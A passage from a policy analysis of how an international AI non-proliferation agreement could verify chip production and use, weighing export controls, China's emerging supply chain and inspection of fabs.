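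Inspectors must also know what the registered chips are doing. They could start with cameras, power measurements and slow network connections that allow a chip to run models but not to help train large ones. Meters built into the chip would be less intrusive, but nobody has a working version secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years to deploy them widely. If the companies started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The chip industry may be less concentrated by then.

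### A rival supply chain

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and the spread of chipmaking is one of them. More fabs in more countries would mean more places to inspect and more governments that would have to agree. Barnett rates the spread as difficult to reverse and warns that nobody will know in advance how much is too much. The paper therefore recommends using export controls early to keep chipmaking concentrated, or at a minimum sending equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later.

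Today, a chip industry built openly in a country that refuses inspectors is a more immediate risk than a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab infeasible because advanced fabs are so large and complex. Scher and Thiergart expect that control of EUV machines and other essential inputs could prevent covert production for years, though highly capable AI might help someone find another way to make chips.

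China's chip industry would be a rival supply chain only if China stayed outside the agreement or later left it. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would count chips at SMIC and CXMT just as they would at TSMC and SK Hynix. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain but still think monitoring production is feasible. A second chain would add perhaps a handful of important fabs to monitor. That chain would matter more if China withdrew, because other countries could no longer stop its production by refusing to sell it chips.

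### Whether denial makes later verification harder

Export controls help a future agreement by keeping chips and fabs in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart note that this reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. Strong controls and good security might make an agreement unnecessary for a while, since the United States could then regulate the most advanced AI through its own laws. But a state that can't buy chips or machines has a strong reason to make its own. If it succeeds, the controls will have helped create an independent supply chain, which makes verification harder and leaves the allies with less to offer in return for inspections.

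Belfield acknowledges that a non-proliferation agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training and domestic supply chains, but replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is small-scale and that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". The first point is a fair defence of the new agreement, but not of the existing controls. The other two claims date from September 2024. Self-sufficiency still looks distant for EUV, but Huawei already sells large numbers of accelerators with Chinese-made dies, and later estimates of smuggling reach hundreds of thousands of H100s.

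Belfield's better argument is that an agreement would let excluded states buy advanced chips again if they accepted inspections, so they would have less need for their own chip industry. Scher and colleagues rely on the same incentive, since members could keep using their existing chips and buy more with a presumption of approval.

That offer's appeal to China would depend on how much China trusted the supply to continue. China would still need American consent for each chipmaking machine, and the United States might leave the agreement or stop approving sales. A cautious Chinese government would probably keep its own fabs running as insurance, even if it let inspectors into them. The United States has the same reason to keep its fabs. An agreement would therefore probably lead to two inspected supply chains, with the cap on production limiting how quickly either country could break out.

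The tension is also much stronger for some controls than for others. For a government that wants to keep verification possible, restricting EUV machines has a large benefit and a fairly small downside, because China is not close to producing a substitute. Restricting etching machines, which China already makes, does less to keep chipmaking concentrated and probably helps Chinese toolmakers win customers.

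Licensed sales of finished chips would increase the number of chips in China, but most would go to large companies with known data centres, so inspectors could find them far more easily than smuggled chips. A government could therefore favour selling some chips while refusing to sell the most advanced chipmaking machines, which is close to how the draft agreement treats its own members. But the draft allows those chip sales only where inspectors can check how the buyer uses the chips, and current export licences do not give inspectors that access.
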